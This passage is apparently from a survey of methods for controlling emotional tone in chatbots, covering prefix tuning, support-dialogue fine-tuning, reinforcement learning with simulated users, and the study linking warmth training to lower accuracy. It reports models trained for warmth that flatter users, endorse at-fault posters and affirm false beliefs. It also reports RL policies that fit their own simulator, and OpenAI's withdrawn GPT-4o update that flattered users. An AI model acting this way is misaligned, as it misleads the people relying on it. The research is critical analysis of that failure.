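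Human judges gave clearer evidence. Five people compared each of 100 pairs of replies. They chose the version with the reward 50.0% of the time and the basic model 19.6% when asked which reply better fitted the emoji, with ties for the rest. They split almost evenly, at 40.6% and 39.6%, when asked which was the better reply to the tweet. The reward therefore improved the emotional fit without making the replies better or worse as conversation.

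Labels from the writer avoid the errors outsiders make when they judge someone else's emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in their own social media posts, then asked other people and several AI models to label the same posts. They measured agreement with F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. The AI models scored 0.40, people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other people scored 0.28. Both classifiers and human outsiders evidently miss much of what the writer meant.

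An emoji is still an imprecise label. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) notes that individuals and small groups interpret the same emoji differently, and that platforms draw it differently. For a chatbot, the reader's impression matters most, so if a writer's emoji expresses something that readers can't find in the words, a model can learn little from it that they would notice. Labels are also unevenly distributed across emotions, and Zhou and Wang had too few examples of fear and disgust.

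### Emotion without emotion words

Affect-LM and the Emotional Chatting Machine's external memory both rely on lists of emotional words. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2019) observed in *Generating Responses with a Specific Emotion in Dialog* that people also convey emotion by combining neutral words, and they built a separate mechanism for each way of expressing emotion.

For explicit emotion, the decoder compares its current state with an emotion lexicon's words for the requested category and uses a weighted average of their embeddings, so the signal can change with each word of the reply. For implicit emotion, a sentence-level classifier steers the network during training towards replies that express the category overall, with or without emotional words. The category labels come from an automatic classifier applied to Chinese social media conversations, as with the Emotional Chatting Machine.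 In Song and colleagues' tests, the system beat its baselines on overlap with human replies, variety and emotional expression.

Shen and Feng found some support for the distinction in their Weibo data. How accurately their system produced each emotion did not simply follow the number of words the lexicon had for it, which they took as a sign that some of the emotion was implicit. Song and colleagues' approach still needs both a good lexicon and a good classifier, so it has two sources of labelling error, while Affect-LM has one.

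### Learned prefixes for a frozen model

All of these systems learned both language and emotion from scratch, from the same conversations. Large pretrained models made it possible to separate the two. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) kept a pretrained model's weights fixed ("frozen") and trained only a short series of vectors, the prefix, that the model processes as if they were extra tokens before the text. The prefix had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. When generating text from tables, prefix-tuning matched fine-tuning if both were trained on the full data and did better if data was scarce.

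*EmoStance*, a system from researchers at ShanghaiTech University, uses prefixes to produce emotional replies. Its frozen model is Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. The system also chooses the emotion, based on the conversation so far.

Four AI models (from DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) labeled every utterance in EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of English conversations about emotional situations. Each model picked one of 136 emoji and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The final label combines the four choices, weighted by confidence. If two models pick a hugging face with confidence 5 and 4, one picks a crying face with 4 and one picks folded hands with 3, the label is 9/16 hugging face, 4/16 crying face and 3/16 folded hands. This produced 76,489 examples, of which 58,829 were used for training.

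An algorithm then sorted the emoji into nine groups, according to the contexts they appeared in and how often the models chose them for the same utterance. The groups have no names. Each has a prototype, a list of 256 numbers that is an average over training utterances. For a new conversation, the system does the following:

1. A text encoder reads the conversation and predicts how much the next reply should belong to each group, for example 0.6 to one and 0.4 to another.
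2. The system averages the prototypes in those proportions to get a control vector.
3. A small trained network converts the vector into eight prefix embeddings, which go in front of the conversation.
4. Mistral writes four replies, and the system keeps the one whose own emotional profile, as the encoder reads it, is closest to the prediction.

Predicting the mixture of groups gave a cosine similarity to the target vector of 0.92 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.32 for predicting the 256 numbers directly.

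Twenty volunteers compared the system's replies with those of seven others, without knowing which was which. All seven used the same Mistral model, and the ShanghaiTech team rebuilt the earlier systems on it. Leaving out ties and cases where both replies were bad, the results were:

| Compared with | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with no emotion control | 49 | 41 | 54.4% |
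| Mistral with emotional instructions in the prompt | 52 | 40 | 56.5% |
| Mistral fine-tuned on the conversations | 62 | 37 | 62.6% |
| Mistral trained on preferred replies (EmPO) | 54 | 39 | 58.1% |
| CASE, an empathetic dialogue system from 2023 | 80 | 22 | 78.4% |
| APTNESS, another from 2024 | 72 | 26 | 73.5% |
| Sibyl, which adds commonsense predictions | 26 | 35 | 42.6% |
| All | 395 | 240 | 62.2% |

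The results against CASE and APTNESS considerably raise the overall win rate of 62.2%. They were the only two systems against which the advantage was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The win rate against the other five combined is about 56%. The results are inconclusive against plain Mistral and against a simple prompt, the alternatives a developer would try first.

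Among the volunteers' reasons, the system did best on using the details of the conversation (75.9%) and making the previous speaker feel heard (73.5%). The question closest to tone was whether the reply suited the emotional situation. The system won 56.0% on that question, too close to an even split to count as a difference.

The system also gave bland replies, a problem Shen and Feng complained about in 2020. A rule that catches stock phrases and replies of at most four tokens flagged 41.9% of the system's replies, compared with 0.6% for the prompted model and 2.3% for plain Mistral. Fine-tuning on the same conversations gave 26.3%, which suggests that the training replies are part of the cause. The rule doesn't measure whether a short reply fits its context, and the volunteers evidently found many that did.

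In separate tests of the system's parts, people preferred the full version over one with an empty control vector 85.7% of the time. This may overstate the vector's benefit, because the prefix network was probably never trained on an empty vector, and its replies may have been worse for that reason alone. Generating four candidate replies and choosing one beat generating a single reply 68.1% of the time, but took four times as much computation.

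### Whether control became less rigid

Continuous signals allow finer shades than a list of labels. *EmoStance* can combine concern and encouragement in any proportion, and it fits the mixture to the conversation, whereas the Emotional Chatting Machine left that choice to the operator. But the vector is a weighted average of nine prototypes, so it can't go beyond them. Because each prototype is itself an average, probably no setting produces an unusually intense reply. An operator also has no obvious way to ask for a slightly less sympathetic tone, because the groups have no names.

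In *VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026), the user writes a target valence and arousal before the prompt, each on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, so "mildly downcast but calm" becomes a pair of numbers. Kim had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, write several replies for each target. A separate model estimated the valence and arousal of each reply, and training then made replies near the target more likely than replies further away. The training changes a small set of added weights. The method uses no emotion embedding, though Kim suggests learned embeddings of the target as a next step.

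The average distance from the target was 0.092, 33% lower than the 0.138 for the same model with the target in a system prompt. The correlation between requested and measured values was 0.93 for valence and 0.75 for arousal. However, a model judge that did not know which method had produced each reply rated relevance lower, at 3.11 out of 5 compared with 3.68 for the prompted model.

Because *EmoStance* freezes the language model, its emotional data does not have to teach the system to write. Training took two to three hours on one graphics card, compared with about a week for each version of the Emotional Chatting Machine. However, the prefix network works only with the model it was trained for. The baseline is also stronger than in 2017, when a plain model ignored the requested emotion entirely. In 2026, a plain model already answers emotional messages well enough that volunteers barely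 preferred the controlled version.

These methods have changed least in their dependence on one set of labels. Affect-LM depends on one dictionary, MojiTalk on three days of Twitter, and *EmoStance* on AI models' readings of a single collection of conversations. In the audit of 120 of those utterances, the three human annotators never all chose the same emoji, and in 81 cases they chose three different ones. In another check, people judged 99.7% of the AI models' emoji plausible. Many emoji can be reasonable for one sentence, so the labels record a few acceptable readings and leave out others. The ShanghaiTech team describes its control space as dependent on the corpus and tested only short English conversations from the same collection.

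Kim relies on EmoBank, about 10,000 English sentences that people rated for valence, arousal and dominance. Two checks partly address the worry. The methods ranked the same when a second scoring model, not used in training, measured the replies. Scorers trained on EmoBank also separated positive from negative tweets almost perfectly, although the tweets came from a different source with independent labels. This second check covers only valence, and arousal was already the weaker scale for both the scorer and the replies. Kim did not test dialect or specialized text on either scale.

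## Fine-tuning on emotional support conversations

The prefix in *EmoStance* leaves the language model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it writes in the new tone by default. The drawback is that developers usually train in only one tone, and most of them want a model that consoles people. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, distinguish this goal from that of the Emotional Chatting Machine. A system for emotional chatting expresses happiness or sadness, while one for emotional support tries to reduce the user's distress.

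### How training puts a tone into the weights

The training data consists of pairs. Each pair has a context X, usually the conversation so far, and a reply Y that the developers would like the model to give. The training loss measures how improbable the model finds that reply:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the reply. The exponential of this loss is the perplexity of the reply, so training makes the desired replies more predictable to the model.

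Suppose the desired answer to the late commuter is "That sounds exhausting," and the model gives "That" a probability of 0.05 as the first token and "You" a probability of 0.40 (these figures are invented). "That" then adds minus the natural logarithm of 0.05, or 3.0, to the sum. For every weight, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If "That" reaches 0.30 after many such steps, it adds only 1.2. The other possible first tokens together become less likely, because the probabilities add up to 1.

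Fine-tuning on emotional support conversations changes weights that the model uses to process every message, so its replies to messages outside the training data also shift. Consoling conversations can therefore change a model's general manner, and unwanted habits spread in the same way.

Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices beside it:

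W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. LLaMA-Adapter, a relative of the prefix method, trains only 1.2 million numbers for a version of Meta's LLaMA with seven billion weights.

### From human conversations to synthetic ones

Hannah Rashkin and colleagues released EmpatheticDialogues in 2019, a dataset of about 25,000 short English conversations between crowd workers. In each, one worker described a situation that matched one of 32 emotion labels, and the other replied without seeing the label. ESConv followed in 2021 with 1,053 much longer conversations, averaging 29.8 messages. In each, one person brings a problem and the other tries to help, and the data records which of eight support strategies the helper used.

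Zheng and colleagues attribute ESConv's small size and its restriction to five scenarios to the cost of collecting it. Language models made such data cheap to produce. In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, a large model rewrites existing replies to be more empathetic, and smaller models train on the rewritten versions.

Chen, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *SoulChat*, argued that when people brought ChatGPT a personal problem, it tended to apologise, describe the problem and list general suggestions, while a professional counsellor would ask questions and listen. They suspected the cause was a lack of large empathetic datasets, especially in Chinese. Through outsourcing firms, they obtained 215,813 questions on 12 topics, such as marriage and careers, and 619,725 long answers.

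ChatGPT, which Chen and colleagues had criticised, then turned these into conversations of several turns, following a stricter prompt that called for empathy, comfort and trust in the counsellor's lines. Proofreaders removed 105,134 poor samples, leaving 2,300,248. The researchers used these to train ChatGLM-6B, an open model with 6.2 billion weights. Training made roughly one pass through the data and took 79 hours on eight graphics cards.

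Three psychology experts rated replies from SoulChat and three other models, including MeChat, an earlier Chinese counselling model. The dialogues came from Chen and colleagues' own data and from a separate collection called SMILECHAT. All the ratings below lie between 1.39 and 1.97, and higher is better:

| Model | Empathy, own data | Helpfulness, own data | Empathy, SMILECHAT | Helpfulness, SMILECHAT |
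|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B, untuned | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.84 |
| MeChat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| ChatGPT | 1.62 | 1.94 | 1.65 | 1.97 |
| SoulChat | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.85 |

Fine-tuning clearly raised empathy but barely changed helpfulness, and the experts found ChatGPT more helpful on both sets. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for empathy).

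The SMILECHAT scores are little evidence of how the model would perform with real clients, because ChatGPT wrote that dataset too, and Chen and colleagues had adapted their own prompt from the method used to create it. They nonetheless take the scores as evidence that the model works well on unfamiliar data. They also filtered out samples that contained words such as "suicide", so the model was trained on few or no conversations with the users in most danger. All four models received a perfect safety score, so that measure doesn't distinguish them.

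### Eleven thousand dialogues for $210

Zheng and colleagues needed far less human writing. They prepared 87 seed dialogues from ESConv, two other collections and the web, covering 36 scenarios such as bereavement, debt and the loss of a pet. They gave ChatGPT some of these as examples and had it write both sides of new dialogues, labelling each of the helper's messages with one of 16 strategies. The first thousand generated dialogues then replaced the seeds as examples for the next round. Reviewers had to correct fewer than 10% of the output. The resulting dataset, ExTES, has 11,177 dialogues, and the calls to ChatGPT cost about $210.

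Students rated 100 of these dialogues and 50 of the seed dialogues on a scale from 0 to 3. The synthetic dialogues scored higher for helpfulness (2.61 against 2.48) and lower for understanding (2.52 against 2.64). Zheng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's answers are simply fuller.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with LoRA, once on ExTES and once on ESConv. Fifty students then discussed emotional problems they chose with the models, for 100 comparisons in all. The students preferred the ExTES model's support overall in 51% of comparisons and the ESConv model's in 21%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for suggestions, at 57% to 21%.

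Zheng and colleagues also trained a third model on ExTES without the strategy labels. The students preferred the version with labels overall (42% to 14%), but for comfort they preferred the one without (47% to 25%). Naming a strategy may help a model give advice but make its sympathy sound more mechanical, though one experiment isn't enough to establish that. Zheng and colleagues did not include untuned LLaMA or a prompted ChatGPT in these conversations, so the results show which dataset was better but not how much fine-tuning achieved.

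They also tested each model on the other's data, using METEOR, a measure of overlap with a reference reply:

| Training data | Tested on ESConv | Tested on ExTES |
|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 24.23 | 24.08 |
| ExTES | 27.07 | 30.67 |

The ExTES model's advantage shrank on ESConv, but it still beat the model trained on ESConv. Some of the seeds for ExTES came from ESConv, so the two sets are not fully independent. The ExTES model's replies were also more varied, so synthetic training data doesn't have to make a model repetitive. On the ESConv test, 84% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 61% for the ESConv model, which was trained on people's conversations.

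### Whether the cited paper shows inflexibility

Dong and colleagues cite both SoulChat and Zheng and colleagues as examples of emotional control by fine-tuning. For their charge that such models are inflexible, they rely on Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. (This is Sreyan Ghosh, not the Sayan Ghosh of Affect-LM.)

Ghosh and colleagues studied whether instruction tuning teaches a model facts and skills. They tuned base models on general question-and-answer sets rather than emotional support conversations, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. For each token of a tuned model's answer, they checked the probability the base model assigned to it.

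LoRA mostly changed tokens in the first 5% of each sentence, in openings such as "However" and in stylistic words. The rest of the answer came from what the model already knew, and training on 326 times as much data made no real difference. Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout the answer. Human experts traced about 87% of a sample of false or useless phrases from fully fine-tuned models to related training examples, compared with 13.9% for LoRA. When asked for the longest and shortest English words, one fully fine-tuned model borrowed from a training example about the longest basketball tournament.

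These findings don't support the charge. The experiments used no emotional training data and didn't test whether a tuned model can change its tone, and Ghosh and colleagues restrict their conclusions to general-purpose datasets and single-turn exchanges. The paper is partly encouraging for emotional tone, because LoRA did learn style, and from only 1,000 examples.

However, a model that copies facts from its training data may also copy condolences. In *EmoStance*'s tests, fine-tuning made Mistral's stock phrases far more common, even though people had written the training conversations.

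### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Imitation requires somebody to write the right reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, removed that need by using reinforcement learning. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a troubled user with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it reasons about how such a person would feel, changes an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the last score, e_T:

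r = e_T / 100

The training program makes replies from high-scoring conversations more probable. With one of the two algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried, GRPO, it compares several conversations that start the same way:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If four conversations end with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, their values of A are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the replies in the last two more likely and those in the first two less likely, in proportion to the size of A. The other algorithm, PPO, estimates how good each reply was and limits how much one update can change the model.

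Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios. The best version used PPO and had the model write out its thoughts before each reply. Its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. On small talk it rose from 37.8 to 62.1, well short of Gemini's 83.3. Scores for mathematics and following instructions fell by less than two points. Versions without the written thoughts drifted towards safe phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone", so reinforcement learning can produce stock replies even with no examples to copy.

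The simulator in RLVER gives reasons for each change of mood, but no correct answer exists to check them against, so the V in the name, for "verifiable", overstates what the method does. By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the user in both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned responses that score well with DeepSeek-V3 in particular.

When Wang and colleagues tested their best model on simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained on these difficult users scored only 44.7 on the same test. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user who seldom responds well gives a weak model too little to learn from. *EIBench* (2026) uses a simulator of intermediate difficulty. It tracks the user's anger and trust, normally lets either change by no more than eight points a turn, and is instructed not to accept an apology too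 quickly.

### The same models on other tests

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, retested RLVER on its own kind of benchmark and two others, each with three judges. They also tested PERM, which needs no simulated user. In PERM, a judge model scores how well the trained model understands the user's feelings, how warmly it writes and whether it meets an unspoken need (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, 2026). The reward is the harmonic mean of these scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply.

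Huang and colleagues' own method, CARE, replaces a fixed reward with a new set of criteria at every turn. A separate model writes the criteria and divides the weight among understanding, emotional validation and help with moving forward. It learned to do so from 1,500 example sets of criteria and 2,800 human choices between replies. All the systems below start from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark and judge | Untuned | PERM | RLVER | RLVER with CARE's reward |
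|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 9.6 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 9.3 | 53.1 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 27.3 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| EQ-Bench 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 49.1 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| EQ-Bench 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| EQ-Bench 3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 17.2 | 26.1 | 95.8 |
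| EMPA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 83.5 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

RLVER gains a lot on SentientBench, which is built on the simulator RLVER trained with, but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, apart from one judge's scores on EMPA. PERM, by contrast, gains modestly on EQ-Bench 3 and almost nothing on SentientBench. These methods therefore depend on their reward much as the Emotional Chatting Machine depended on its classifier.

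CARE improves on every test, but the size of its gain depends heavily on the judge. On EMPA, one judge gave the trained model 95.8 and another gave it 38.4. The human evaluation is firmer evidence for CARE. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose its reply 51.5% of the time, against 24.6% for RLVER and 23.9% for a third system. CARE also helps stronger starting models less. On EQ-Bench 3 with DeepSeek as judge, it added 6.6 points to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2.9 points to one four times as large.

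In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user whose needs for soothing and guidance change. The need for guidance is greatest at moderate arousal, and soothing takes the remaining weight. Their method, NeMo, trains on a reward that weights changes in mood and thinking by these needs, measured two turns ahead. If the current weights are 0.8 for soothing and 0.2 for guidance, a reply that improves mood by 10 points and thinking by 5 earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. If one improves and the other worsens, the two changes are weighted equally.

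They tested it on new simulated users, on users whose needs followed different patterns, and on a counselling benchmark called PsyDial, which draws on real conversations and has a scale of 1 to 5:

| Model | New users | Users with different patterns | PsyDial, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 58.9 | 51.6 | 2.34 |
| SoulChat | 29.5 | 30.1 | 1.93 |
| IntentionESC (imitation) | 57.5 | 42.4 | 2.74 |
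| ESCoT (imitation) | 56.5 | 41.4 | 2.64 |
| RLVER | 66.9 | 69.9 | 2.96 |
| NeMo | 79.1 | 73.4 | 3.11 |

SoulChat and three similar counselling models did worse than an untuned model. SoulChat's base model dates from 2023, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training. The results for the two newer imitation methods are more informative. Both beat the untuned model on PsyDial, but they lost about 15 points when the users' patterns changed, twice as much as the untuned model did. This is better evidence for the claim of inflexibility than the paper Dong and colleagues cite, and it applies to learning from fixed examples. The two reinforcement learning methods held up well, although NeMo had the advantage of training on the same kind of simulated user.

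### One threshold for every user

In RLVER's training, 24.6% of the simulated people secretly hope the model will tell them they were not to blame. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, repeated the training with this share varied from 0 to 50%. They then gave the models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters at fault and half not at fault. They counted how often a model told a poster they were not in the wrong without naming any fault of theirs.

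The untuned model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Fine-tuning on data without validation-seekers barely changed that figure, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share of the data raised it by 3 to 4 points. These models could still distinguish posters who were at fault from blameless ones, but they endorsed both more often.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 13 points when they made no request and by 11 when they asked the model to say if they were wrong. During training, the model isn't given what each user wants, and the opening message reveals little about this, so it learns a single standard that earns a good average reward. The mix of simulated users acts as a dataset, and training on it also changes responses to people who want the opposite of what a quarter of those simulated users wanted.

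Zhang and colleagues also tried stating each user's goal during training. The model then endorsed users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users than the untuned model. Its endorsements matched actual fault no better than before.

Common tests for sycophancy and emotional intelligence barely detected the change. Other teams had released six usable models trained with empathetic reinforcement learning. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than their base models did. Kardia-R1 did so 64% of the time, compared with 30% for its base model. These models differ from their bases in data, reward and algorithm, so the cause is less certain than in the controlled runs. Training for warmth can also reduce accuracy, although *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality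 and Reliability* disputes, in its title, that empathy is to blame.

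## Training five models to sound warm, and what it did to their accuracy

The main evidence that a warm tone can reduce accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, an Oxford Internet Institute study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models on friendlier versions of ordinary chatbot replies, then compared each with its original on questions with known answers. The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or had already stated a wrong answer.

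Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendliness, good intent and trustworthiness. Research on human conversation finds that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant. Because language models learn from human writing, the team hypothesized that training a model to sound warm might also make it more reluctant to contradict the user.

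### Friendlier versions of real replies

The training data came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted them into factual questions, creative writing, technical help, requests for advice, refusals and everything else. They drew equally from each group so that the models would be warm across different kinds of conversation and keep the ability to refuse. The sample had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

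OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote every reply. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the instructions it used. GPT-4o had to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and say "we". It also had to keep every factual detail and add very little length. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had done so.

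They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, and GPT-4o. They trained the four open models with LoRA at rank 8, while OpenAI's fine-tuning service updated all of GPT-4o's weights.

To measure warmth across thousands of replies, the team used SocioT Warmth, which compares how probable a text is after a warm introduction and after a cold one:

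warmth(Y) = log P(Y | "My friend said") − log P(Y | "The stranger said")

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, supplies the probabilities. If a reply is twice as probable after "My friend said" as after the cold equivalent, the score is log 2, or 0.69. The full measure also uses "lover", "mentor" and "idol" on the warm side and "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator" on the cold side. Scores climbed steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models as they stood at that point.

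In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Letian Shi and colleagues had people rate pairs of replies for empathy. SocioT Warmth gave the higher score to the reply people found more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But empathy and warmth aren't the same thing, and human raters in the *Nature* study did find the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

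### Errors on questions with known answers

The test had four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. A set they call Disinfo asks about conspiracy theories. They used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the others. GPT-4o marked the answers against a key and agreed with one human marker on 90% of a sample and with another on 86%. The marking was lenient, since one correct statement anywhere in a rambling reply was normally enough for it to count as correct.

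Each question appeared in nine versions. One was plain, and the other eight added a sentence or two in which the user expressed happiness, sadness or anger, treated the model as a close friend, a superior or a subordinate, or described the stakes as high or low. A sad user might begin "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Each version also had a variant in which the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

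On plain questions, the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the question set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for the model and the question set. Errors rose by about 60% in relative terms.

Some mistakes look like reluctance to disappoint the user. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral Small began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said many people believe, with good reason, that he did. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the same title (2026), a warm model called it fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief during a heart attack. Other mistakes are harder to explain that way. The warm GPT-4o named World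 War II as the deadliest war that the United States stayed out of, then added that the country had played a significant role in it.

The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 points to 8.87 across messages expressing sadness, anger or happiness, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Neither anger nor happiness alone made a significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.24 points.

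When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were already 7.6 points worse on the same questions without the false belief, so only the remaining 3.4 points reflect extra sycophancy. When users also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

### How 7.43 becomes "+10 to +30"

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates 10 to 30 points higher for warm models, which seems not to match an average of 7.43. The figures for each model in the 2025 version explain most of the difference. These are the increases in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets:

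| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The first column averages 6.8, or 7.43 after the regression's adjustments. About a third of the combinations of model, added statement and belief show increases of 10 points or more, nearly all of them from Mistral Small and Qwen 32B. The range in the abstract therefore describes the bad cases, not the typical one. In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warm chatbots are up to 30% less accurate, which confuses percentage points with per cent. In its worst case, Qwen 32B's accuracy fell by 27.5 points, or 36%, from 76.8% to 49.3%.

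The table also shows that sadness greatly widened the gap for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral Small and GPT-4o, so the 11.9 figure is an average over models that behaved quite differently. The largest commercial model in the study was the least affected.

### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning on any text can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The warm models scored within three points of the originals, except Llama 8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. A developer relying on tests like these would have noticed nothing wrong with four of the five models.

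Reply length might also have contributed to the errors, because shorter answers have less room for correct information. The warm models wrote less, averaging 734 characters against 877. Errors fell by 0.32 points for each additional 100 characters, so the 143-character difference explains less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

The most important control was training models to sound cold. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to strip the warm replies of empathy, encouragement and the word "we", leaving short, direct answers, and then trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. On plain questions, Llama 70B's accuracy rose from 78% to 85%, while Qwen 32B's fell by about one point. The cold models made fewer errors than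 the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

This is good evidence that the conversations and the training settings did not cause the loss by themselves. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the study included no model trained on ChatGPT's original replies. Cold replies are also more concise and direct, which may help with factual questions for reasons unrelated to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

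In their last control, Ibrahim and colleagues did no training and instead gave Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o a system prompt with the same description of a warm, close friend. Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions rose by 4.4 points, while Qwen 32B's fell by 4.1. When users stated false beliefs, they report drops of up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. The drops are smaller in the 2025 version, which averages over the four question sets. Qwen's largest drop there was 11.8 points, when the user also treated the model as a close friend, and Llama's was 3.7, when the user was also sad. They conclude that prompting can produce a similar trade-off, but a smaller and less consistent one.

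The researchers left refusals out of the count on every set except Disinfo, which may have biased the results. The original Llama 70B declined 633 medical questions and its warm version only 50. If the declined questions were the hard ones, leaving them out made the original look better than it was. But they amounted to less than 5% of that model's medical answers, so the effect can't be large.

Ibrahim and colleagues consider their method conservative in some respects, since they trained on general conversations rather than the intimate ones a companionship app might use. They also tested questions with clear answers, though they found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice as well. In other respects the study may overstate the risk, because commercial developers may train models more carefully, and messages that combine a personal disclosure with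 a factual question may be rare. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had already released an overly agreeable model a year earlier, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that was meant to improve the model's default personality, but users found that ChatGPT flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed. By 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

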